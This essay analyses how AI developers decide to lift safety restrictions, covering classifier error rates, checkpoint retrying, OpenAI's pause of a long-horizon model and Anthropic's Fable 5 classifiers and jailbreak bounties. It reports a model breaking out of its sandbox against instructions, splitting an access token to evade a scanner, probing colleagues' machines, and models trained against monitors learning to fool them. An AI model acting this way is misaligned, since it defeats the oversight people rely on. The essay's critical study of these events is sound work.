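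The table shows the chance that a model with a low score is unsafe in the example. It keeps the 95% for safe models fixed and varies the other two inputs.

| Chance of being unsafe before the test | 10% of unsafe models score low | 30% score low | 80% score low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2% | 3.4% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 2.6% | 7.3% | 17.4% |
| 40% | 6.6% | 17.4% | 36.0% |

A developer who can't rule out any of these inputs should plan for 36%, so that they can't pick whichever starting estimate lets them release on schedule. But if the ranges are wide enough, this rule will always mean holding the model back. The table is then more useful for showing which input needs better evidence.

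### From an estimate to a decision

Let each release option have a benefit and a loss that follows if the model is unsafe. The units can be anything, as long as they are the same for both. With invented values and a 7.3% chance that the model is unsafe, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Benefit | Loss if unsafe | Expected loss | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 5 | 100 | 7.3 | −2.3 |
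| Limited release | 3 | 20 | 1.5 | +1.5 |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The low score justifies a limited release but not a full one. Without the test, the 20% chance that the model is unsafe would have given a limited release an expected loss of 4. That is more than its benefit of 3, so the developer would have had to hold the model back. If unsafe models often recognise the test, the low score reduces the chance only to 17.4% and the expected loss to 3.5, which is still more than the benefit. In that case, the developer should release nothing.

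A full release has a positive net value whenever the chance of a loss is below 5%, but a limited release may be worth more. At 4%, the full release is worth 1 and the limited release 2.2. Going from limited to full adds 2 to the benefit and 80 to the possible loss, so it is worthwhile only when the chance is below 2.5%. A rule that lifts a restriction whenever the benefits of a full release exceed its risks will therefore lift some restrictions that should stay.

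By this standard, one of the nine entries in the earlier table supports a full release, five support a limited release and three support no release. With a starting estimate of 20%, a full release would require a test on which fewer than about 10% of unsafe models score low. To show this by the 3/n rule, a developer would need to build about 30 unsafe models, and the test would have to catch them all.

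The losses are as uncertain as the probabilities. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) estimate the harm from each kind of attack by multiplying the number of attempts in a year by the chance of success and the harm per success. They subtract the harm that would happen without AI, then multiply the rest by a number that depends on how the developer releases the model. This number is 1 for access through a public API and lower if only approved users have access. It can be above 1 if the developer publishes the model's weights, because anyone can then copy the model and remove its safeguards. In the example above, it is 1 for the full release and 0.2 for the limited one.

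Anterola and colleagues stress that their values are illustrative and that the evidence is weakest on how much each form of release changes the harm. For biological risks, they found too little evidence to propose a numerical limit. A developer can still check how large an error in its figures would change the decision. At 7.3%, the limited release is worthwhile as long as the possible loss is below about 41, so it would pass even if limiting access removed only 60% of the loss instead of 80%.

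How much a restriction reduces risk depends on the harm. Limiting a model to selected users keeps out most people who would misuse it, but does much less to stop the model from breaking out of its test environment by itself.

Expected loss also treats a 1% chance of losing 100 as no worse than a certain loss of 1. Many people would disagree when the losses are deaths. *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* (Newman, Raman and colleagues, 2025) recommends setting risk thresholds with margins of safety to allow for uncertainty. In this example, a developer might require a chance below 1%, rather than 2.5%, for a full release.

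### Retrying until a model passes

The 7.3% figure applies only if the developer tested one model once. In practice, a developer saves many checkpoints (versions of a model at different stages of training) and can keep testing them until one scores low.

Suppose a line of models has a 20% chance of being unsafe. If it is unsafe, every checkpoint shares the same fault, and each has an independent 30% chance of scoring low. The chance that at least one of ten such checkpoints scores low is then 1 − 0.7^10, or 97%. A safe line would almost certainly produce a low score too, so knowing only that one of up to ten checkpoints scored low reduces the chance that the line is unsafe from 20% to 19.5%.

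A failure is much more informative than a pass. If the first checkpoint fails and the second passes, with no relevant change in between, the chance that the line is unsafe rises to just over half. An unsafe line produces this sequence 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.3) and a safe one less than 5% of the time (0.05 × 0.95). If the developer reports only the second result, the evidence appears to support release, even though the two results together are grounds for alarm.

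*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, a post on an AI safety forum, argues that retrying after a failed test can be harmless. In its example, a developer has a list of training ideas, 10% of which produce an aligned model. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model with a random idea, discards it if it fails, and tries another. The first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, no matter how many failed before it. Bayes' rule gives the same probability for a model that passes a single test.

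The two results differ because the post assumes a new model each time, which may really be aligned. Ten checkpoints from one training run may be ten chances for the same fault to go unnoticed. A commenter on the post raised a similar objection, expecting that either many of the ideas would work or almost none would. Retrying can also be less effective when the checkpoints are very similar. If all ten always got the same result, an unsafe line would have a 30% chance of passing, however often the developer tried. For a line with a lasting fault, the true figure is between 30% and 97%.

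A developer can limit the problem by recording every attempt and keeping a second test that isn't used to choose the checkpoint. If the second test has the same error rates and makes its errors independently, a low score on it reduces the chance from 19.5% to about 7%. If the developer changed the model between attempts, the earlier failures count for less only if there is evidence that the change removed the fault itself.

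### Training against the classifier

A developer can train a failing model to pass instead of discarding it, for example by penalising it whenever the classifier flags it. The forum post predicts that the model's chance of being aligned would then stay at the original 10%, because a small change is enough to make a misaligned model pass. It illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers to translate a sentence and soon finds a real speaker. The other advertises the sentence on a poster, and the first passer-by looks up the translation.

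If training made unsafe models score low as often as safe ones, a low score would leave the example's starting estimate of 20% unchanged.

Recent experiments give some support to this worry. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models penalised by a monitor still learned the unwanted behaviour, and also learned to respond in ways that made the monitor less accurate. Simulated monitors that were less accurate but had uncorrelated errors worked better, perhaps because they had no consistent weakness for the model to exploit.

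A classifier can also stop working after training that did not target it. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites such a failure in a deception probe and warns against concluding that a model has learned to hide what it knows when this happens. The probe may always have detected the expected answer rather than the truth, in which case it will fail once the two differ.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) offers evidence on the other side. The researchers rewarded a model using a probe run on a frozen copy of its weights, so training could not alter what the probe read. They also required the model to produce natural text. Learning the intended behaviour was easier for the model than fooling the probe, although the researchers accept that this could change with more training.

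A low score may still be useful after a model has been trained against the classifier, but the classifier's old error rates no longer apply. The developer has to measure them again on the trained model or use a different classifier. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to the forum post, argues that some measures of alignment are better used in training and others are better saved for evaluation, because how well a developer can measure the result depends on which measures were left out of training.

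The reserve classifier also has to make different mistakes from the one used in training. Two classifiers built from the same base model and the same labels may miss the same harmful behaviour. A developer could test for this by training a model against one classifier, finding the harmful behaviour that remains, and checking whether the other classifier catches a smaller share of it than before training.

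### A higher bar for lifting than for imposing

In 2023, Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a scheme for deciding when developers should pause and resume work. If tests find that a model has dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses and notifies other developers, who pause similar work. They resume only after studying the danger and adding adequate safety precautions. The threshold for resuming is harder to meet than the one for pausing. For example, a developer might impose a restriction when the chance that a model is unsafe rises above 5% and lift it only when the chance falls below 1%.

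If a developer used the same threshold to impose and lift a restriction, chance variation in the scores could make them switch the restriction on and off for a model close to that threshold. Setting the threshold for lifting the restriction below the one for imposing it prevents this.

A pause also tends to follow bad news, which should raise the starting estimate of the chance that the model is unsafe. Suppose an incident raises that estimate to 80%. A low score on the original test, which 30% of unsafe models pass, then reduces it to 56%. When the developer started from 20%, the same score reduced it to 7.3%. The developer would need six independent low scores of that quality to get from 80% to below 1%, compared with three from 20%.

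A stricter standard also keeps more safe models restricted. If a safe model has a 95% chance of scoring low on each of six independent tests, it has a 26% chance of failing at least one. A developer who can build one test that unsafe models rarely pass will do better than one who combines many weak tests.

The main criticism of the scheme is that nobody has defined "adequate". *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a forum post from 2026, says Alaga and Schuett leave the term open for each capability. The post's author searched company frameworks and policy research with Claude's help and found numbers for the level of capability that should trigger action. Apart from a set of security levels for protecting a model's weights, the search found no numbers for what must be true before a developer resumes. The usual wording is that a developer must reduce the risk to an "acceptable level",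 which leaves "acceptable" undefined.

An informal search like this could have missed something, but more systematic work suggests the same conclusion. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), which polled 166 experts, observed that it was unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them. Anterola and colleagues describe companies' existing thresholds as ad hoc and say they often depend on internal tests that outsiders can't check.

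A developer can define the term in advance, at least for a monitor. It could commit to restoring access only if the monitor catches all of 300 serious cases that nobody used to build it, which would support a miss rate below 1%. It could also limit the share of harmless sessions that the monitor interrupts and have an outsider decide which cases are serious. People would argue about these numbers, but they could do so before anyone knew whether the model had met them.

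### How OpenAI restored access to its long-horizon model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes how the company paused internal use of a model that year and later restored it. OpenAI had built the model to work by itself for long periods, and the model had already disproved a conjecture in geometry. When OpenAI gave some staff monitored access, it saw failures that its existing tests had not caught.

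In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions called for a submission to GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, which was supposed to block outside access, and submitted the result to GitHub. In another task, a scanner stopped it from using an access token, a kind of password for software. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them when the program ran. A classifier that scored each step separately might not have flagged either piece.

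OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. It also built a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it until the user has checked what the model is doing.

To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a "small set" of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. It then restored limited internal access. When it published its account several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

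OpenAI didn't report the number of cases, the miss rate or the false-alarm rate. It also didn't name an outside reviewer or a criterion set before the test, or say whether the replayed cases were separate from those it had used to design the safeguards. If the monitor had caught all of, say, 20 serious cases, its true miss rate on such cases could still be as high as 14%. OpenAI also notes that the model didn't necessarily repeat the same misaligned action in a replay, so knowing the number of cases wouldn't be enough to work out how many actions the monitor had a chance to catch.

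The judgement of severity is also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model ran a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop on that machine, but the command timed out. In another, it explored other machines without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. These cases did little damage partly because the attempts failed, and a monitor that misses such attempts may also miss one that succeeds.

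OpenAI may still have been right to restore access. It returned the model only to limited internal use under monitoring, and it had made the first version of the safeguards deliberately conservative. By the earlier calculation, this step risked a smaller loss than a public release and required less evidence. The weeks without a serious incident are further evidence, but only for the kinds of incident that the monitor can detect. An outsider can't tell from the published account whether the evidence was good enough even for this limited step.

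The forum post adds that one day later, OpenAI disclosed an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. It happened during an evaluation that OpenAI had deliberately run without its deployment safeguards. The incident shows that evidence about a model with its safeguards can't justify running one without them, but it doesn't show that the new monitor fails when it is running.

OpenAI was more specific during a separate pause in September 2026, after an agent in training reached the public internet through a gap in its network restrictions. According to Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming. These conditions were public before OpenAI decided whether to resume, so outsiders could judge the decision against them. But the second condition required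 only more testing and set no standard for the results.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October and described its evidence about three weeks later, in more detail than it had in July. It had set teams of agents to break out of their closed environments. They found ways to reach the internet, and OpenAI made repairs and tightened restrictions in response. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors. A test that finds real weaknesses is more convincing than one that finds none, because it shows that the testers can find them. But the company's statement does not rule out routes that are harder to exploit, and OpenAI was still judging its own work. In a separate review, two safety organisations, METR and Redwood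 Research, had found other weaknesses in its internal systems. OpenAI told them it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports two more details relevant to the July decision. OpenAI found that its monitoring had underrated the severity of some cases of outside access, which makes an unexplained "low-severity" label harder to accept. OpenAI also decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model from the September incident. This avoids retesting a model with a known fault until it passes, although a new model trained in the same way could develop the same fault.

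### Fixed score rules and their critics

A fixed score rule would lift a restriction whenever the score fell below a number chosen in advance. Supporters value its consistency, speed and resistance to commercial pressure. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, argues for thresholds set in advance, though not specifically for classifier scores. Its *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) warns that decisions may become more ad hoc without them, and describes a threshold as the point at which a model needs closer inspection or stronger safeguards. That is a good reason to restrict a model that crosses the threshold, but it doesn't show that a model below it is safe to release.

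A fixed rule treats every score alike but can still give unequal protection. In the example at the start, the same low score left a 7.3% chance that the model was unsafe in one case and a 17.4% chance in the other. Protection may also differ between companies' rules. Anterola and colleagues argue that thresholds are so hard to compare that a company can claim to meet commitments like its competitors' while applying weaker standards.

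A rule for lifting a restriction can set a fixed limit on risk, or it can limit how much risk the model adds to what is already available. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) points out that a fixed limit could hold back a careful developer while others release models with weaker safeguards. A limit that moves with what is already available could lead to "risk creep". If each release may be 10% riskier than the one before, the risk can grow to about 2.6 times its starting level over ten further releases.

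Speed is a strong reason to rely on classifier scores for single requests, where a person can't review every case, and for imposing a restriction during an incident. It is a weaker reason for lifting a restriction, because a classifier can score a model's answers quickly but measuring the classifier's errors takes far longer. A fixed rule saves that time only by skipping the measurement.

The best reason to have a rule is probably that it helps a company resist commercial pressure to release a model. Newman and colleagues call thresholds one of the only mechanisms by which companies may be willing to refuse a release. It is harder to approve a model that has failed a published test than one that has only worried some of the staff. But the company that wrote the rule can usually rewrite it. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports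 that in August 2026 OpenAI said its safety rulebook was outdated and being rewritten. Anthropic had listed cyberattacks as a risk for which it had yet to set a threshold, and it dropped the category from its policy in February 2026, as Anterola and colleagues record.

Neither change is proof of commercial pressure. OpenAI was tightening its internal controls at the same time, and a rule that can never change would soon be out of date. Both changes were at least public, whereas a company that relies on unwritten judgement can lower its standards without anyone outside noticing. Retrying checkpoints is a more serious threat to a fixed rule, because a developer can do it without changing the rule.

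Critics also object that scores measure only known dangers. Tech Policy Press' *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* points to weak justification for numerical thresholds and limits on the validity of safety assessments. OpenAI's tests of its long-horizon model missed what the model did in use, which supports the objection. But human judgement had not prevented those failures either, and limited use under monitoring revealed them. The objection is therefore a strong reason against a full release based on a score, but a weaker one against a small, reversible release.

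The warning that a fixed rule encourages developers to optimise for the score is well founded if they train on the score or keep choosing models by it, but much weaker if they use the test once, on a model they have already chosen. The people who build the next model will have seen the results, so a developer who wants to keep the rule has to keep obtaining new tests.

If a high score automatically keeps the restriction in place and a low score only opens a review, the process keeps most of the benefits of a fixed rule. Commercial pressure can't easily get a failing model approved, and a developer who lowers the score without making the model safer still has to explain to the reviewers how many earlier checkpoints failed.

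## Releasing a model behind a classifier, as with Claude Fable 5

A developer can also release a model it considers too dangerous for the public if a safeguard classifier blocks the dangerous uses. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Over the next two months, Anthropic took the model offline because of a US government order and retrained two classifiers, one to block more requests and the other to block fewer.

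### One model with two names

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of the same model, with identical weights. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to vetted partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. Another classifier covers work on building frontier language models. Anthropic had first planned to degrade answers on that topic without telling users.

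Anthropic tested the model with and without these classifiers. Without them, it was far better at developing exploits than Claude Opus 4.8, the company's previous public model. In one biology exercise, pairs of one biologist and one language model expert used it to plan a defence against an imaginary crop disease. The pairs finished in 16 hours, and graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Anthropic concluded that the unprotected model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 scored about the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks.

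When a classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, Opus 4.8 can answer instead. In Anthropic's apps, this fallback is automatic and the user sees a notice. Companies that use the model through the API get a refusal with a reason, unless they have turned on the fallback. A false alarm does less harm with a fallback because the user still gets an answer, so the developer can block more requests. This works only if the weaker model is itself safe. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 doesn't have the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests.

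A classifier protects against people who use the model through the developer's service, but not against someone who steals the weights. Anthropic thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's unprotected biological abilities, for example by theft. A filter for dangerous topics would also do little about misbehaviour by the model itself. The public release created new opportunities for such misbehaviour, such as undermining research at another AI company that uses the model. Anthropic assessed that risk separately and called it very low.

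### How Anthropic builds its classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the method Anthropic has built on. Staff first write a constitution, a list of plain-language rules for what to block and what to allow. The one for chemical weapons, for example, blocks help with purifying restricted chemicals and allows explanations of school chemistry. A model without safety training then writes requests and answers that fit each rule. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these examples, and a model invents new attacks. Anthropic trains the classifiers on the results, along with harmless material from contractors. To cover a new danger, staff can edit the constitution and generate new examples.

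The 2025 system had an input classifier, which checked the user's request, and an output classifier, which checked the answer as the model wrote it. After each token (a word or part of one), the output classifier estimated how likely the whole answer was to be harmful. If this score passed the threshold, the system stopped the answer. The user had already seen the text up to that point, so the classifier had to detect harm early.

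Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past a model's safeguards on most questions in a field. About 183 people actively participated, and Anthropic estimates that they spent more than 3,000 hours in total. They tried to get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. No jailbreak they reported produced answers to all ten with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

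The researchers looked for universal jailbreaks because making a weapon takes many steps. If an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues give a similar calculation as an illustration, with some allowance for partial answers. Real attackers may do better, since they may need help with only a few steps.

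The prototype was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's website. An improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. It also blocked more than 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% for the model alone. The prototype had withstood thousands of hours of human attack in the bounty programme, but the programme did not test the improved version. The study therefore did not show that the version practical enough to run could withstand the same attacks.

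Anthropic chose the improved version's thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible within a limit on false alarms, rather than by capping the miss rate. On one public set of longer conversations, for example, the classifiers could raise the false-alarm rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. A developer who chooses thresholds this way has to measure the miss rate afterwards and decide whether it is acceptable.

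The bounty programme also uncovered a fault outside the classifiers. One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it resulted from a programming error that let up to 128 tokens through after the output classifier raised a flag. Testing a classifier alone would not have revealed the error.

### The later system

The 2025 result did not hold for long. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that testers later found four universal jailbreaks in a system of the same design, after an average of 27 hours' work. One weakness was that the output classifier read each answer without the request, and some answers look harmless without it. Anthropic replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier, which reads the request first and then the request and answer together.

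This took more compute, so the researchers added a lightweight first stage that checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second, more accurate classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a probe of the model's internal activity, which adds almost no compute because the model already produces that activity when writing its answer. When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores with nearly equal weights. This works well because the probe and the second classifier tend to make different mistakes.

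The table compares four versions. A bypass counts as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, and each of those answers had at least half the detail of an unprotected model's.

| System | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Live traffic refused | Computing cost relative to oldest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
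| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The cost saving is large, but the evidence for better protection is weaker because it comes from so few bypasses. If the final system were as easy to bypass as the oldest, we would expect about four serious bypasses in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of seeing one or none. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between versions.

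No tester in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak in either of the two-stage systems. But Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks in the first system, using considerable effort and automated tools. When a bounty programme finds no universal jailbreak, the result is therefore evidence of what its participants could do in the time they spent, and better-equipped attackers may still find one.

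The final system ran on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025 without blocking anything. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic, fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges the probe flagged. That refusal rate doesn't apply to Fable 5, whose classifiers cover many more subjects and are deliberately stricter.

### The safety margin

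After Fable 5's return, Anthropic explained that it sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, are part of a security professional's job but dangerous when attackers do them. Low-risk dual uses mostly help defenders, and benign uses include debugging and fixing known flaws. The classifiers are meant to block the first two groups, but they also block a large share of the third and some of the fourth as a safety margin.

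Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that, besides reducing misses, the margin limits the damage from small bypasses. A trick that makes a request look only slightly safer than it is may get a probably harmless request past the classifier, but not a plainly dangerous one. Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much wider margin than any earlier model. At the end of June, Anthropic judged that every bypass reported so far had worked only on requests in the margin or similar ones.

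Such a margin gives no protection against a universal jailbreak, which by definition works on the dangerous requests too. It also makes errors harder to count. In its report on Fable 5.1, the model's successor, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. A developer who applied that definition strictly could leave out harmless requests that it blocked on purpose, which would make the false-positive rate look lower than it is for users. The rate should include every harmless request that the classifier flags, whatever the reason.

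### Suspension and return

On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government applied export controls to both models. According to Anthropic's statement, which IT-Online published, the order barred access by foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

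The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic examined the report with Amazon and the government and concluded that the bypass had not exposed any ability unique to its newest models. In Anthropic's tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

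Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in the report, and said the classifier stopped the technique in over 99% of cases. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards. On 26 June, the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

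Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". Its announcement doesn't include CAISI's results, so readers can't tell what the researchers tested or how often the safeguards failed. If CAISI thought the old safeguards were that strong, it is also unclear how much the new classifier contributed to the decision to lift the controls.

### What the 99% figure supports

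The "over 99%" block rate is Anthropic's own measurement for one technique. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* repeat it on the company's authority. Anthropic published no sample size with the figure, which could describe a technique that got through once in 200 attempts or once in 2,000. At one in 200, the observed block rate would be 99.5%, but the true miss rate could be as high as 2.4%. At one in 2,000, that limit would be about 0.24%.

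The choice of attempts Anthropic counted also matters. The company trained the classifier specifically to block this behaviour, and didn't say whether it kept the test cases separate from the training cases. If the attempts were all rewordings of one prompt, they would be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent attacks. Even a large and careful test would support only the claim that Anthropic had fixed this particular bypass. It wouldn't measure how many others exist, or how long it would take someone to find the next one.

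A block rate is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but didn't say how much more often. Part of the improvement may come from blocking more requests of every kind. Without both rates for the old and new classifiers, outsiders can't tell whether the new one is better at recognising the technique or just stricter.

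The figure matters even less if, as Anthropic argues in defending the original release, the bypass gave access only to routine defensive work that other models can do. Blocking it would then have done little to reduce the danger that made the classifiers necessary. The relevant measurement would be how often the classifiers miss requests for help that only a model of this class can give. Anthropic also says that when the technique does get through, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker, but this isn't reassuring because the company hasn't explained how it judged the answers.

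### Whether safeguards have to be unbreakable

Anthropic complied with the order but disagreed that one narrow bypass justified recalling a model. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases by leading developers. It also suspected that no company can currently make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and expected someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak.

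According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern, so the company was arguing against a standard it had inferred from the order. Anthropic had some outside support. Infosecurity Magazine reported on 15 June that cybersecurity experts were urging the government to lift the ban, and The Decoder notes that it was well known before Fable 5's release that perfect protection is impossible.

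Testers have found universal jailbreaks in Anthropic classifiers that had once seemed to resist them. At Fable 5's launch, the company reported that more than 1,000 hours of a new bounty programme had produced no universal jailbreaks, but also that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short period of testing. A rule that requires unbreakable safeguards would in practice ban the release of any model that is dangerous without them.

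Some people would accept such a ban for the gravest harms. A miss rate of one in 1,000 is not very reassuring if a single success could contribute to an epidemic, or if an attacker can publish a bypass for others to copy. Anthropic itself withheld the first model of this class from the public in April because of the model's hacking abilities. The company argues that several layers of protection, known as defence in depth, can make a bypass either narrow or very hard to find, and give the company time to notice it.

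Officials could also have had good reason to suspend access even if they didn't expect the classifier to be perfect. When someone first reports a bypass, it may be hard to tell whether it is narrow or the first sign of something broader, and a temporary restriction gives officials time to find out. This justifies a short suspension but not an indefinite one, and how strongly it does so depends on how many people lose access. Whatever standard the government began with, it lifted the controls even though the model's maker openly said that more bypasses would follow.

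### A scale for rating bypasses

Part of the trouble in June was that companies and governments had no common way to describe how serious a bypass was. Anthropic is developing one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its draft, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, uses four criteria:

| Criterion | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can do the same | The output significantly speeds up even experts |
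| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work | The technique is already public |

The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), where each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the capability gain is zero, the bypass is rated level 0, whatever its other scores. The assessor can't lower the final level but can raise it, for example if the bypass exploits a weakness that will take a long time to fix.

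According to Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the bypass added little or no capability, so it would probably have ranked at or near the bottom of the scale. The government might have disagreed about the capability gain, but both sides would have known that this was the point in dispute.

Capability gain depends on what else is available. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A bypass that let a model discover the flaw then would have scored high, while one that does so today scores zero because every scanner detects it. Scoring this way makes sense for a single bypass, but it also means that the same behaviour becomes more acceptable as other companies release stronger models, which is the "risk creep" the Frontier Model Forum warns about.

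Discoverability can change much faster. A technique that only one trusted researcher knows gets a low score, but the score jumps if someone else finds the technique or it is published. An assessor who relies on secrecy to keep the level down should therefore work out what the level would be without that secrecy.

The scale rates bypasses that someone has already reported, so it can't show how many remain undiscovered. It also doesn't specify what should happen at each level. For the most severe class, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity, but its announcement sets no level at which it would suspend a model. Anthropic has already used the scale's terms to report that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out bypasses at lower levels.

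### The cost to harmless users

At launch, Anthropic said that its early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions. That figure covers all users, most of whom don't ask about biology or cybersecurity. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the day after the release, the question "What is protein?" sent a user to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the question normally.

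*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that independent evaluators encountered the classifiers much more often. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of tasks in a general index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It refused about 35% of tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. Vals AI, another testing company, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

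Vals AI also showed that an average can hide how much refusals lower scores on particular tests. When it counted refusals as failures and didn't use the fallback, Fable 5's overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%.

An informal test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, used 120 multiple-choice exam questions from a public collection, 15 in each of eight subjects. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of them, or 36%, while Opus 4.8 answered all 120. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions in school biology, 11 in virology, 9 in college chemistry and 8 in college medicine. They blocked none in computer security, mathematics, philosophy or econometrics.

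The overall 36% depends on the choice of subjects, so it doesn't estimate how often ordinary users are blocked. The results for single subjects are more useful, but they come from small samples. All 15 biology questions were blocked, but the true block rate for such questions could be as low as 82%. In the three unrelated subjects, where none of the 45 questions were blocked, the true rate could be as high as about 6%. The test also used the first 15 questions in each subject instead of a random selection, and its results describe the classifiers only at the time of the test.

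The test's write-up emphasises that the classifiers blocked school biology more often than virology, but that difference rests on four virology questions that got through and could be due to chance. The write-up also calls the biology blocks a misfire, but Anthropic later confirmed that it had deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. The effect on students is the same either way, but the main fault therefore lay in how broadly Anthropic had drawn the policy, and retraining the classifier on the same constitution would not have fixed that.

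### The August change to biology

Anthropic narrowed the policy on 7 August. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and external experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help users with lab results, symptoms and coursework, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5.

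The change lifted a restriction, so the miss rate matters as much as the reduction in false alarms. Anthropic wrote that it had verified the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful biology and for research that could be used for good or harm. Its announcement included no miss rate for the old or the new classifier.

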